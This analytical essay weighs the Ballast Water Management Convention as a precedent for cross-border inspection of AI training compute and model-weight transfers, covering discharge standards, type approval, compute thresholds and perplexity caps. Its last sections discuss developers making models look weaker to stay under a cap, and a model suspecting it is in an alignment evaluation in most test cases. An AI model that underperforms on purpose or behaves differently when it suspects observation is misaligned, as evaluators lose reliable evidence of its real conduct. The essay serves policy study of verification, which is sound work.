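# The Ballast Water Management Convention as a Precedent for Inspecting AI Training Compute and Model-Weight Transfers

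## Ballast water, AI training and the argument from one to the other

Ballast water is water that a ship takes on to keep its balance and later discharges, often in another country, along with any organisms living in it. The Ballast Water Management Convention (the Convention) limits the living organisms a ship may discharge and lets the country where the ship docks inspect the ship. States adopted the Convention in 2004 at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and it came into force in 2017. It is one of several shipping treaties that let officials of one country board foreign ships and check privately owned machinery against a technical standard.

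Some people who work on international rules for artificial intelligence want a similar system, in which one country could check how much computing another country's developers use to train AI models and where the finished models go. Whether the Convention is a good precedent depends on how closely the two cases match.

### How species travel in ballast

A cargo ship that has just unloaded rides too high in the water, so the crew pump harbour water into tanks in the hull to lower it. According to IMO's public guide, *Ballast Water Management*, this also reduces stress on the hull, improves side-to-side stability, propulsion and steering, and compensates for changes in the weight of cargo, fuel and fresh water. At the next port, the crew pump the water out as the ship loads cargo.

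Ships that take on ballast water in a harbour also take on bacteria and other microbes, small invertebrates, and the eggs, cysts and larvae of larger species. Researchers who sampled ships arriving in Chesapeake Bay from foreign ports found, on average, about 830 million bacteria and 7.4 billion virus-like particles in each litre of ballast water, according to the National Academies' *Aquatic Invasive Species in the Great Lakes*, a chapter by an expert committee advising on shipping in the lakes. An invasion can follow only if some of the organisms survive the voyage, tolerate the new water and breed there. Only a few need to do so, because an established population grows without further arrivals by ship.

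Biologists suspected early on that ballast water could carry species to new seas. In 1903 an Asian alga appeared in great numbers in the North Sea, and in 1908 C. H. Ostenfeld published a report tracing it to the Red Sea or the Indian Ocean. Scientists did not begin to review the problem in detail until the 1970s. Canada and Australia, which had particular trouble with invasive species, took it to IMO in the late 1980s.

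Aquatic species travel in ballast water, but they also cling to hulls, escape from aquaria and bait buckets, and swim through canals. A ballast tank is a better route than a hull into a freshwater system such as the Great Lakes, because an organism on a hull has to cross the Atlantic in salt water, while one in a tank of fresh water does not. An analysis commissioned by the National Academies committee identified 59 non-native species established in the lakes since 1959, when the modern St. Lawrence Seaway opened, with ballast as the leading route for about 55 per cent of them. Less conservative analyses put the share at 65 or 70 per cent.

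### The zebra mussel

The best-known of these arrivals is the zebra mussel, a small striped freshwater species from the region of the Black, Caspian and Azov seas. The way it reproduces makes it well suited to travel in ballast tanks. A female can release up to a million eggs in a spawning season, and within three to five days of fertilisation they become free-swimming larvae that can travel long distances, according to *Faster monitoring of the invasive alien species (IAS) Dreissena polymorpha*, a paper on detecting the mussel in rivers.

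The mussel turned up in Lake St. Clair, between Lake Huron and Lake Erie, in 1988. The National Academies committee considered it almost certain that ships in international trade had brought it in freshwater ballast. From there it spread through all the Great Lakes, into hundreds of smaller lakes and rivers, and down the Mississippi as far as New Orleans. By January 2008 it had reached a reservoir in California. *Open water dreissenid mussel control projects* (2023), a review of attempts to get rid of the mussels, attributes much of this later spread to recreational boats and their equipment; ocean-going ships had little to do with it.

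Zebra mussels feed by filtering plankton from the water, and in Lake Erie they became numerous enough to change the food web. The water cleared, light reached deeper, and nuisance algae grew along the shores. The mussels also take up metals and organic pollutants, which can pass to the fish and waterfowl that eat them. Most of the expense arose because the mussels settle in dense masses on hard surfaces, including the inside of any pipe that draws raw lake water. Power stations, waterworks and factories had to pay to clear them out and keep them out.

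How much they have paid is uncertain. *Invasive Species*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives $750 million to $1 billion for 1989 to 2000. O'Neill (2008), a specialist at Cornell University and New York Sea Grant, testified that the total for 1989 to 2007 was between $1 billion and $1.5 billion across 23 states, with electricity generators bearing about half and drinking-water plants almost a third. That estimate covers only infrastructure and extrapolates from a detailed 1995 study that O'Neill's organisation revisited ten years later.

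Haubrock, Cuthbert and colleagues (2022), in *Economic costs of invasive bivalves in freshwater ecosystems*, arrived at far larger sums by adding up the estimates in a global database of invasion costs. For North America between 1980 and 2020, they count $18.2 billion in 2017 dollars for the zebra mussel alone, and a further $31.7 billion in entries that combine it with the related quagga mussel. Only about 10 per cent by value of the database's costs for freshwater bivalves worldwide met their test for high reliability. It seems safe to say that the zebra mussel has cost North American power and water plants at least around a billion dollars, and the full cost may be many times that. Haubrock and colleagues also found that, of the $1.7 billion in recorded spending on managing invasive freshwater bivalves, $1.6 billion was spent after they had invaded and about $2 million on measures beforehand,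 which explains why governments wanted a treaty aimed at preventing new arrivals.

### Flag States, port States and the Convention in outline

Every merchant ship has the nationality of its flag State, the country that registers it, certifies it and answers for its compliance with international rules. The flag State need not be the owner's country, so a Greek owner may register a ship in Liberia. The port State is the country whose port a foreign ship is in. A ship keeps the same flag State for years, but its port State changes each time it docks in another country.

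Port State control is the inspection of foreign ships by the port State, which has the power to detain them. IMO's *Port State Control* describes it as a "second line of defence" and leaves the primary responsibility with the flag State. Member governments negotiate rules at IMO, which does not inspect ships itself. The relevant body for ballast water is the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), where the states that have joined the Convention (the Parties) can amend its technical annex.

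The Convention sets two standards. D-1 requires a ship to exchange its ballast at sea, far from the coast, and D-2 limits the living organisms in the water it discharges. Most ships need treatment equipment to meet D-2, and a government must first test and approve the design, a step called type approval. The flag State issues a certificate to all but small ships, and the crew log every ballast operation in a record book. Article 9, as reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Convention for the Control and Management of Ships' Ballast Water* (2021), allows a port State's officers to check the certificate, read the record book and sample the water. They may go further if the certificate is missing or they have clear grounds to doubt it. Parties apply the same requirements to ships of states outside the Convention, under a rule of "no more favourable treatment".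 According to IMO's *Implementing the Ballast Water Management Convention*, D-2 took effect in stages, with new ships having to comply at once and existing ships having up to seven years. Alongside this, governments began an experience-building phase, a trial period in which they gather data and generally do not penalise a ship solely for failing a discharge test.

The Convention defines ballast water by its purpose, as water taken aboard to control a ship's trim, list, draught, stability or stresses, so an inspector has to know what the water is for as well as what is in it. IMarEST's *Ballast Water Management* (2015), a draft manual from a professional body of marine engineers, notes that water in a dredger's hopper falls outside the definition.

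### Training compute, clusters and weights

The AI models at issue consist largely of numbers, called model weights, that determine what a model produces in response to an input. Developers set these weights by training the model. A computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with further batches. A large language model is trained on trillions of tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word.

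Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or one multiplication. One can estimate the total from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Take 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, that run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days. They perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. One can also estimate it from the model. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, the usual rule of thumb is

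training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the model formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the chips in the hardware example could have trained roughly this model. The hardware formula relies mostly on facts about a building and its running hours, while the model formula requires the numbers of weights and training tokens, which developers often don't disclose.

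A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that can train a model, usually housed in one data centre. The chips are linked because they must constantly pass results to one another during training. The host State is the State on whose territory the cluster stands. It might not be the home country of the company that owns the chips or of the company that rents them.

Training produces the model's weights. At two bytes each, 400 billion weights take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who holds them can run and modify the model on far less hardware than it took to train. A weight transfer is the movement of a copy to another country or holder. It can happen through sale, theft, publication on the open internet or routine copying between a company's own data centres.

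### Why some people want checks across borders

The case for verification starts from mistrust between rivals. A government that limits its own developers loses ground if others carry on, and it cannot take their word that they have stopped. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a long explainer for general readers, argues from game theory that a slowdown by one side alone does not work, then surveys ways each country might check on the other.

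Arms control negotiators have disagreed over inspections before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a comprehensive nuclear test ban and differed mainly over how many on-site inspections each side would accept in a year. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

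Specialists are cautiously hopeful that AI can do better. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that states can constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with many such agreements is likely feasible, even at short notice, given a lot of political will and some participation by the countries under scrutiny. It also names the main difficulties. Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same compute. Developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites. It is hard to tell what a chip is doing when its owner wants to hide it, and highly capable AI systems bring threats of their own. The paper includes protecting weights against theft among the tasks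 that must start early.

Compute and weights need rather different checks, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats rules on large-scale compute separately from rules on models, data and code. It considers evidence from the chips, from equipment outside them, and from the people who work with them.

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement verifies either training compute or weight transfers. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, agreed after a September summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump,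 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the United States, the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety pact with President Trump in September. It includes independent audits, but the commitments are voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek wider agreement on common standards for increasingly capable AI before it passes a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the attempt, but adds the condition that the United States and China must take part. None of these reports describes one country gaining a right to inspect another's clusters.

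### The argument in six premises

Few authors have compared AI with this treaty directly, so the argument has to draw on shipping law and the literature on AI verification. In its simplest form, the argument is that countries already deal with an invisible harm that crosses borders by inspecting what carries it, and could do the same with AI.

In shipping, the carrier is the ship. If the aim is to limit training compute, the carrier in AI is the training cluster. If the aim is to control weight transfers, it is the copy of the weights, together with the drive or cable it travels by. The developer's home country would have roughly the role of the flag State, and the host State, or the State that receives the weights, would have the role of the port State. The conclusion follows only if six things are true.

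1. A measurable property of the carrier can stand in for the harm. Nobody can look into a ballast tank and see a future infestation, so D-2 sets limits on living organisms by size and, for a few microbes, by kind. The usual candidate in AI is training compute: a number of FLOP would stand in for whatever the finished model might do. A rule on weight transfers could borrow the same number, by asking how much compute went into the model.

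2. The carrier must come under the authority of a state that has reason to check it. A ship enters port and submits to the port State, whose own waters will receive the ballast. The AI version needs some state that has legal power over the cluster, or over the place where the weights arrive, and that wants the check to happen.

3. An inspector can check the carrier quickly without taking the owner's secrets. Under the Convention, analysis of a sample may not unduly delay a ship, and an owner whose ship suffers undue delay can claim compensation. For a cluster, the premise means that an inspector could establish how much training has taken place there without halting the work or carrying off the developer's code, data or weights.

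4. A state can stop at its border what crosses the border. A port State can forbid a ship to discharge, detain it or turn it away. Chips cross borders on their way into a cluster, and weights cross them on the way out, so a state relying on this premise would have to notice one or the other in time to block it.

5. States will join, and duties can begin before the technology is mature. When governments adopted the Convention, suitable treatment systems were not yet readily available, as IMO acknowledges, and states joined in sufficient numbers all the same. Many of the tools for verifying AI still await design or a prototype. A treaty concluded soon would have to start with cruder checks and tighten them later.

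6. The scheme reduces harm, and one can tell that it does. With ballast, this means fewer invasions than there would otherwise have been, in waters that species also reach by other routes and where a newcomer can go unnoticed for years. One alien alga escaped detection in the Great Lakes from 1988 until 1994, the National Academies committee noted, although it was a dominant member of the plankton. With AI, it means fewer dangerous models in training or in the wrong hands, and some way of knowing that the inspections were the cause.

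## Performance standards for ballast discharge and for AI training

Premise 1 requires a measurable property of the carrier that can serve as a proxy for the harm. The Convention has two standards. D-1 governs process, meaning what the crew must do with the water, and D-2 governs results, whatever approved method the crew used. The AI laws now in force in the European Union and California use training compute to identify which developers have extra duties. Most of those duties concern process, and neither law has a counterpart to D-2.

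### Exchange at sea

Under D-1, a ship replaces at least 95 per cent of its ballast, by volume, with water from the open sea. The crew can empty and refill each tank, or pump three times its volume of sea water through it while it is full. If the incoming water mixes perfectly with the water in the tank, the share of the original water left after k tank volumes is e^(−k), so three volumes leave just under 5 per cent.

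A ship should exchange its ballast water at least 200 nautical miles from land, in water at least 200 metres deep, or, if it can't, at least 50 nautical miles from land at the same depth. According to the treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the ship need not leave its route or delay its voyage to do so, and the master may skip the exchange if it would endanger the ship. Many ships on coastal routes therefore never had to exchange their ballast water.

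Exchange works because coastal species seldom survive in the open ocean and oceanic species seldom survive in harbours. In a 2011 report, the National Research Council put the average reduction in live coastal organisms at 88 to 99 per cent when crews exchange ballast thoroughly. But D-1 fixes the share removed, so the number left depends on how many were in the tank. If exchange removes 95 per cent, a tank that started with 100,000 coastal organisms per cubic metre still has 5,000, and one that started with 100 has five.

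The US Coast Guard tried to define effective exchange for the Great Lakes as a limit on coastal organisms. Results varied between ships, voyages and even tanks on one ship, so it settled for a salinity test that counted water saltier than 30 parts per thousand as exchanged. The National Research Council's *Policy Context for Regulating Live Organisms in Ballast Discharge*, a chapter of the 2011 report, notes that this test is less reliable for voyages between sea ports, where the harbour water may already be that salty.

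The same chapter reports that a ship carrying cargo could be exempt from the rules by declaring that it had no ballast on board, and nobody checked. By the mid-1990s a large share of the ships entering the lakes carried at least some cargo. Some may still have had a full ballast tank or two, and even "empty" tanks held leftover water and sediment containing living organisms. The United States and Canada began checking all of these ships' tanks only in 2006.

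### The discharge limits

D-2 sets five limits, two on organisms grouped by their smallest dimension and three on microbes that matter to human health. Laboratories count the microbes in colony-forming units (cfu), the number of colonies that grow from a sample. The last column of the table shows the total each limit would allow a ship to release in 30,000 cubic metres of discharge.

| What is counted | Limit | Upper bound for 30,000 m³ |
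|---|---|---|
| Viable organisms of 50 micrometres or more | fewer than 10 per cubic metre | 300,000 |
| Viable organisms from 10 up to 50 micrometres | fewer than 10 per millilitre | 300 billion |
| Toxin-producing *Vibrio cholerae* (cholera) | less than 1 cfu per 100 millilitres | 300 million cfu |
| *Escherichia coli* | less than 250 cfu per 100 millilitres | 75 billion cfu |
| Intestinal enterococci | less than 100 cfu per 100 millilitres | 30 billion cfu |

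The alternative limit for cholera is less than 1 colony-forming unit per gram of zooplankton, the small drifting animals on which the bacteria can live.

A ship can therefore comply and still release almost 300,000 of the larger organisms in one port call. The limit for the smaller size class allows a million times as many organisms per cubic metre, because the drafters expected that class to be mostly single-celled algae and the larger class to be animals, which are scarcer.

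IMarEST's *Establishing benchmarks in compliance testing by port State control* (2013), a paper the marine engineers' institute submitted to IMO, points out that a bloom of large algae can put more than 100 million organisms of over 50 micrometres into a cubic metre of water. To meet the D-2 limit of fewer than ten, a treatment system can leave alive no more than about one in ten million. More than half of the zooplankton are often under 50 micrometres, so large numbers can survive in water that passes. Apart from three indicator microbes, D-2 does not cover organisms smaller than 10 micrometres, although some toxic algae are that small, as are more than 90 per cent of the plant plankton in many coastal areas.

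### Where the limits came from

Negotiators set the numbers with rather little science to guide them. In October 2002 IMO's working group had a draft with two options for a short-term treatment standard. One would have required ships to remove or inactivate 95 per cent of a set list of organisms. The other would have allowed up to 125 live zooplankton per litre, which is 125,000 per cubic metre, provided none above 100 micrometres could be detected. GloBallast (2003), an IMO programme that helped developing countries prepare for the treaty, printed the draft with a warning that the values were placeholders. The working group thought the final figures should have a solid scientific basis and that the concentrations did not yet have one.

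Nine months later, two or three options remained. According to IMO's record of the July 2003 session, the strictest drew on a paper from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body. The committee left the figures in brackets to show that they were not agreed, and sent the text to the conference that adopted the Convention the following February.

The National Research Council traced what it could of the reasoning behind the standard. The size classes very roughly match the main groups of plankton, and they also match what engineers expected shipboard filters to catch. The limits for *E. coli* and enterococci reflect existing standards for water that people come into contact with. Cholera is on the list largely because Brazil was worried about pathogens reaching its ports. The US delegation failed to get stricter limits but secured a clause that lets each Party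 set its own stricter rules. MarineLink, a trade news service, reported at the time that not every type of vessel could yet meet the agreed standard, and that the Convention provided for a review before it took effect.

American regulators then tried to set limits stricter than D-2. In 2009 the Coast Guard proposed a first phase that applied D-2 and a second with a limit 1,000 times stricter for most organisms. Wisconsin set a limit 100 times stricter than D-2 for existing ships, then returned to D-2 combined with exchange at sea after reviewing the available technology. IMarEST argued that even a limit 100 times stricter, or one large organism in ten cubic metres, would have been impossible to measure with any precision.

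The U.S. Coast Guard's *Practicability Review* later found no data showing that any system could meet a stricter standard than the existing one. *Revisiting the basis for US ballast water regulations* (2017) disputes the evidence behind the US rules. It re-analysed the data a scientific advisory committee had used in 2011, along with newer results, and found that some systems could meet a zooplankton limit ten times stricter. D-2 may therefore be looser than the best equipment allows. Biological evidence is needed to determine whether it is loose enough to allow invasions.

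### Propagule pressure and the risk of invasion

A propagule is any living material that can start a population, such as a cell, an egg, a larva or an adult. Propagule pressure is the quantity, quality and frequency of propagules arriving in one place. An invasion becomes more likely as more propagules arrive and as they arrive more often.

D-2 limits the density of organisms in ballast water, but the risk of establishment also depends on how many are released in total. A ship that discharges 1,000 cubic metres with nine large organisms in each releases 9,000 of them. A ship that discharges 30,000 cubic metres at the same density releases 270,000, and D-2 treats the two alike. The National Research Council's chapter on the mathematics, *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, calls this mismatch the central conceptual difficulty in turning population biology into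 a discharge standard.

One of the simplest models in that literature gives each arriving individual the same small, independent chance of founding a population. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

P = 1 − e^(−αN)

where α is very nearly the chance for a single individual. Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is one in a million and that all the organisms belong to one species. If an untreated discharge holds 30 million of them, an invasion is practically certain. Cutting that to 300,000, roughly the D-2 limit for a large ship, brings the chance down to 26 per cent. A further hundredfold cut, to 3,000, brings it to 0.3 per cent. The same proportional reduction buys very different amounts of safety depending on where on the curve it starts.

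When animals are scarce they may fail to find mates, which gives the curve an S shape and makes small releases safer than the simple model implies. This does not apply to species that reproduce without mating, such as the water flea *Daphnia retrocurva*. The National Research Council cites an estimate that a discharge at the D-2 limit would give *D. retrocurva* a 27 per cent chance of establishing itself, while other zooplankton had lower or negligible chances.

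Evidence from other habitats supports the general link. Among squirrels introduced around the world, the number released accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in whether a population lasted. That is a strong effect for one variable, but other factors account for nearly half the variation.

The US agencies had asked the National Research Council to evaluate invasion risk under the various limits that regulators had used or proposed. Its committee concluded that it could not do this with any certainty because of "a profound lack of data and information". Nobody had tracked organism density in ballast over the decades when the known invasions occurred. Researchers had used stand-ins such as the number of ship arrivals, but the committee found no evidence that any of these reliably represented density. The committee still considered it abundantly clear that a large cut in propagule pressure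 makes invasions less likely, other things being equal. *Assessing the Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Invasion Risk in Ballast Water*, the National Research Council's short brief on the report, describes a benchmark such as D-2 as a logical first step, to be followed by experiments and at least ten years of field measurements.

For ballast, premise 1 is true in a weak sense, because organism density is part of the physical cause and lowering it lowers the risk. No one has shown that ten organisms per cubic metre is safe, or that it is much safer than twenty. Governments adopted the number anyway, which suggests that an AI treaty would not have to wait for a proven threshold either. It would still need a quantity linked about as directly to the harm.

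### Type approval and water the tests did not cover

A common type of treatment system filters out the larger organisms, then kills the rest with ultraviolet light or a chemical such as chlorine. A system that uses an active chemical needs IMO's approval of that chemical as well as the government's type approval. The type-approval tests take place on land and aboard ship. On land, a facility runs water full of organisms through the equipment at its rated capacity. Under IMO's guidelines for these tests, the average of the discharge samples from each test cycle must not exceed the D-2 concentrations.

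Such a test shows that a system works only if the water would have failed without treatment. Cohen and Dobbs (2015), in *Failure of the Public Health Testing Program for Ballast Water Treatment Systems*, checked this for the microbe limits, at a time when governments had certified 53 systems. Each test included a control, water that went through the same steps without treatment. In 95 per cent of the cases where officials had accepted a result as proof that a system brought microbes below the limit, the control was below the limit too. The limits came from standards for water people touch, which may be why much of the test water already met them.

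The finding concerns only microbes. Old Dominion University, where Dobbs worked, noted in its announcement that the study does not address larger organisms, the main concern for invasions like the zebra mussel's. Test sites often lack enough of these larger organisms, so staff add cultured plankton. IMarEST warned that these artificial mixtures can die off through predation and competition in ways that natural populations do not.

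Governments agreed in 2014 to revise the test guidelines, finished the revision in 2016, and then made the rules binding. IMO's *Code for Approval of Ballast Water Management Systems* (BWMS Code, 2018) requires self-monitoring and validation of a system's design limitations, the water and operating conditions in which it is supposed to work. Systems installed on or after 28 October 2020 need approval under the Code. For systems installed earlier, the approving government only had to take the older guidelines into account, so many ships still carry equipment that never went through the stricter tests.

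In muddy harbours and rivers, the filters in a ship's ballast water treatment system clog, flow drops and alarms shut the system down while cargo is waiting. *Interim Guidance on the Application of the BWM Convention to ships operating* (2024), a notice from the Korean Register, which surveys and classes ships, attributes such failures to port water that exceeds the design limitations written on the systems' certificates.

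The evidence is mixed on whether the water is to blame, as shipowners and some governments claim. India, Japan, Liberia and ICS's *Challenges in complying with the BWM Convention requirements for existing ships operating* (2023) cites a report which found that variable water quality causes problems for certain technologies, but that a properly designed, installed and maintained system does not depend on water quality alone. The report contains no specific recommendations because the Convention defines "challenging water" only by the conditions used in type-approval tests.

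IMO responded in March 2024 with its *Interim Guidance on the Application of the BWM Convention to Ships Operating*, which lets a ship bypass its treatment system as a last resort and describes how to decontaminate the tanks afterwards. *Proposal for converting the Interim guidance on the application of the BWM* (2026), submitted by the Republic of Korea, the United Arab Emirates and four shipping associations (ICS, BIMCO, INTERTANKO and WSC), asked IMO to simplify this procedure and make it permanent. The proposal did not get enough support that spring, according to The Shipping Tribune's *Ballast Water*, and a revised submission followed. Operators had reported recurring trouble with water quality in a 2025 BIMCO survey covering more than 3,200 ships. BIMCO's *Progress at IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee* (2026) reports that work on the Code's testing requirements was continuing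 in May 2026, eight years after the Code was adopted.

Critics object to relying on approvals at all. In *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges*, Chen and nine co-authors compare the Convention with early controls on sewage works, where authorities approved a plant when it opened and then did not monitor its discharge. They report that newly fitted systems passed their commissioning tests while reducing organisms only about sixteenfold, far less than type approval requires, and that about half of the discharges sampled during the trial period exceeded the limits. They also say that some makers have since removed the filters, which exposes the equipment to larger organisms than it was designed or tested to handle. Several of the ten work for companies that sell treatment, testing or related services, so they would gain from the compulsory sampling they recommend.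 Still, a certificate seems to be decent evidence that a design can work but poor evidence that a particular ship's discharge is clean.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards the total. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

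California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish information about each new one and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

To see what these numbers mean, take the model formula from the background section and write it as

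C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of weights (parameters) and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The six comes from counting. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, so four more. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, and for models that use only part of their weights on each token, N is the number in use.

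The earlier example, a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below California's. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the developer could train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens, or train one with about 900 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens.

How long this takes depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and its later B200 about 2.25 × 10^15. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

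| Number of chips | Days on H100s | Days on B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 129 |
| 50,000 | 58 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 13 |

Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic can roughly halve these times. Under both laws, an operation counts the same at either precision, so the switch does not change the total.

The main difference from D-2 is that exceeding a compute threshold triggers duties, whereas a ship whose ballast exceeds D-2 may not discharge it. A developer may train and release a model at ten times the California threshold if it completes the required paperwork. Exceeding the threshold does not in itself mean that the model is unsafe.

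The Convention does have something closer to a compute threshold, which is ship size. Ships of 400 gross tonnage and above must undergo surveys before they get their certificate. Ships just below that size can spread mussels too, but tonnage is easy to establish and picks out most of the ships worth checking. Heim and Koessler (2024) make a similar case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny, but advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

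A treaty that banned training runs above a compute threshold would use the threshold to decide which models may be built, rather than which must be tested, and errors would then be more serious. A harmless model above the threshold would not get built, whereas under a testing requirement its developer would only run some unnecessary tests. Either rule would miss a dangerous model below the threshold, but a ban would give developers a much stronger reason to aim just below it.

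### Why compute tracks capability imperfectly

Compute became the usual measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can estimate it from hardware, and it helps predict a language model's performance. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows over many orders of magnitude, as long as the developer scales up the model and the data together.

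The same amount of compute can produce quite different models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compares two Google DeepMind models trained with similar compute. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. The gain came almost entirely from dividing the compute differently between weights and data.

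Training methods also improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that pace, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, putting the same abilities well below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. Both laws provide for updates, which would have to continue as methods improve.

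Developers can also pass on abilities from a large model to a small one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes fine-tuning an existing model of 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger reasoning model. The small model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without the large model's examples. Most of the compute behind the better result had gone into the large model. The European preamble would count the part of this compute spent on generating the examples, provided that the developer disclosed it.

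Finally, a model can do better if it has more time to work on an answer, but C does not include the compute this takes after training.

Compute is therefore a weaker proxy for risk than organism density. A ballast tank with fewer organisms has fewer that could found a population, but a model trained with less compute may still be as dangerous as last year's largest. On the evidence so far, premise 1 supports using compute to decide whom to inspect, as long as someone keeps updating the threshold, but it does not support a permanent threshold below which training counts as safe.

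### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested measuring the model itself by its perplexity, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

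Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over T tokens,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_T)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of the inverses is 256, and its fourth root, 4, is the model's perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

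This rule would regulate results, so it would be closer to D-2 than any compute threshold is. It would account for better algorithms and data, because the predictions reflect both. The safeguards condition would also make it stricter than current law, since a company could not exceed the limit first and complete the paperwork afterwards.

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now at Anthropic, replied on 4 December. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published the company's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it much better at them without making it better at predicting text. A company at the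 limit could therefore keep making its models more capable with little change in their measured perplexity.

Gaming is also a serious concern. A developer who wants to stay under a cap on ability has to make a good model look worse, which is easier than making dirty water look clean, as a shipowner cheating on D-2 must do, because even light further training can spoil a model's predictions on ordinary text. Testers would also have to convert scores to a common unit such as the character, since models divide text into tokens differently, and they would need fresh text that no developer had trained on. Those technical problems seem solvable. The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer, since a growing part of what models can do comes from that kind of training.

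### Testing models that suspect a test

If neither compute nor perplexity will serve as a pass mark, regulators could test directly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. This would be the closest AI equivalent to type approval, and in one respect it should work better. Treatment systems of the same design can differ in how a shipyard fitted them and how a crew maintains them, but copies of the same weights are identical, so a test of one copy covers all the others until somebody modifies the model or gives it new tools.

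Tests of AI safeguards could easily repeat the mistake that Cohen and Dobbs found. If testers ask a model for help with a weapon and it gives none because it doesn't know the answer, they might wrongly credit its safeguards. The equivalent of the untreated control is the same model with its safeguards removed, and the test counts only if that version gives the dangerous help. An outside tester needs the developer's cooperation to get that version.

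A test may not show how a system behaves in normal use, and this problem is more serious for AI than for shipping. Chen and co-authors complain that people in the shipping industry recommend special preparations before a commissioning test, which crews don't repeat in normal service. But the equipment itself behaves the same in a test facility as in a harbour, given the same water. A language model can pick up signs that a situation is artificial. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

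That figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, since it might have acted the same way anyway. But when the model suspects a test in nearly every case, testers have very few other cases for comparison, and good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

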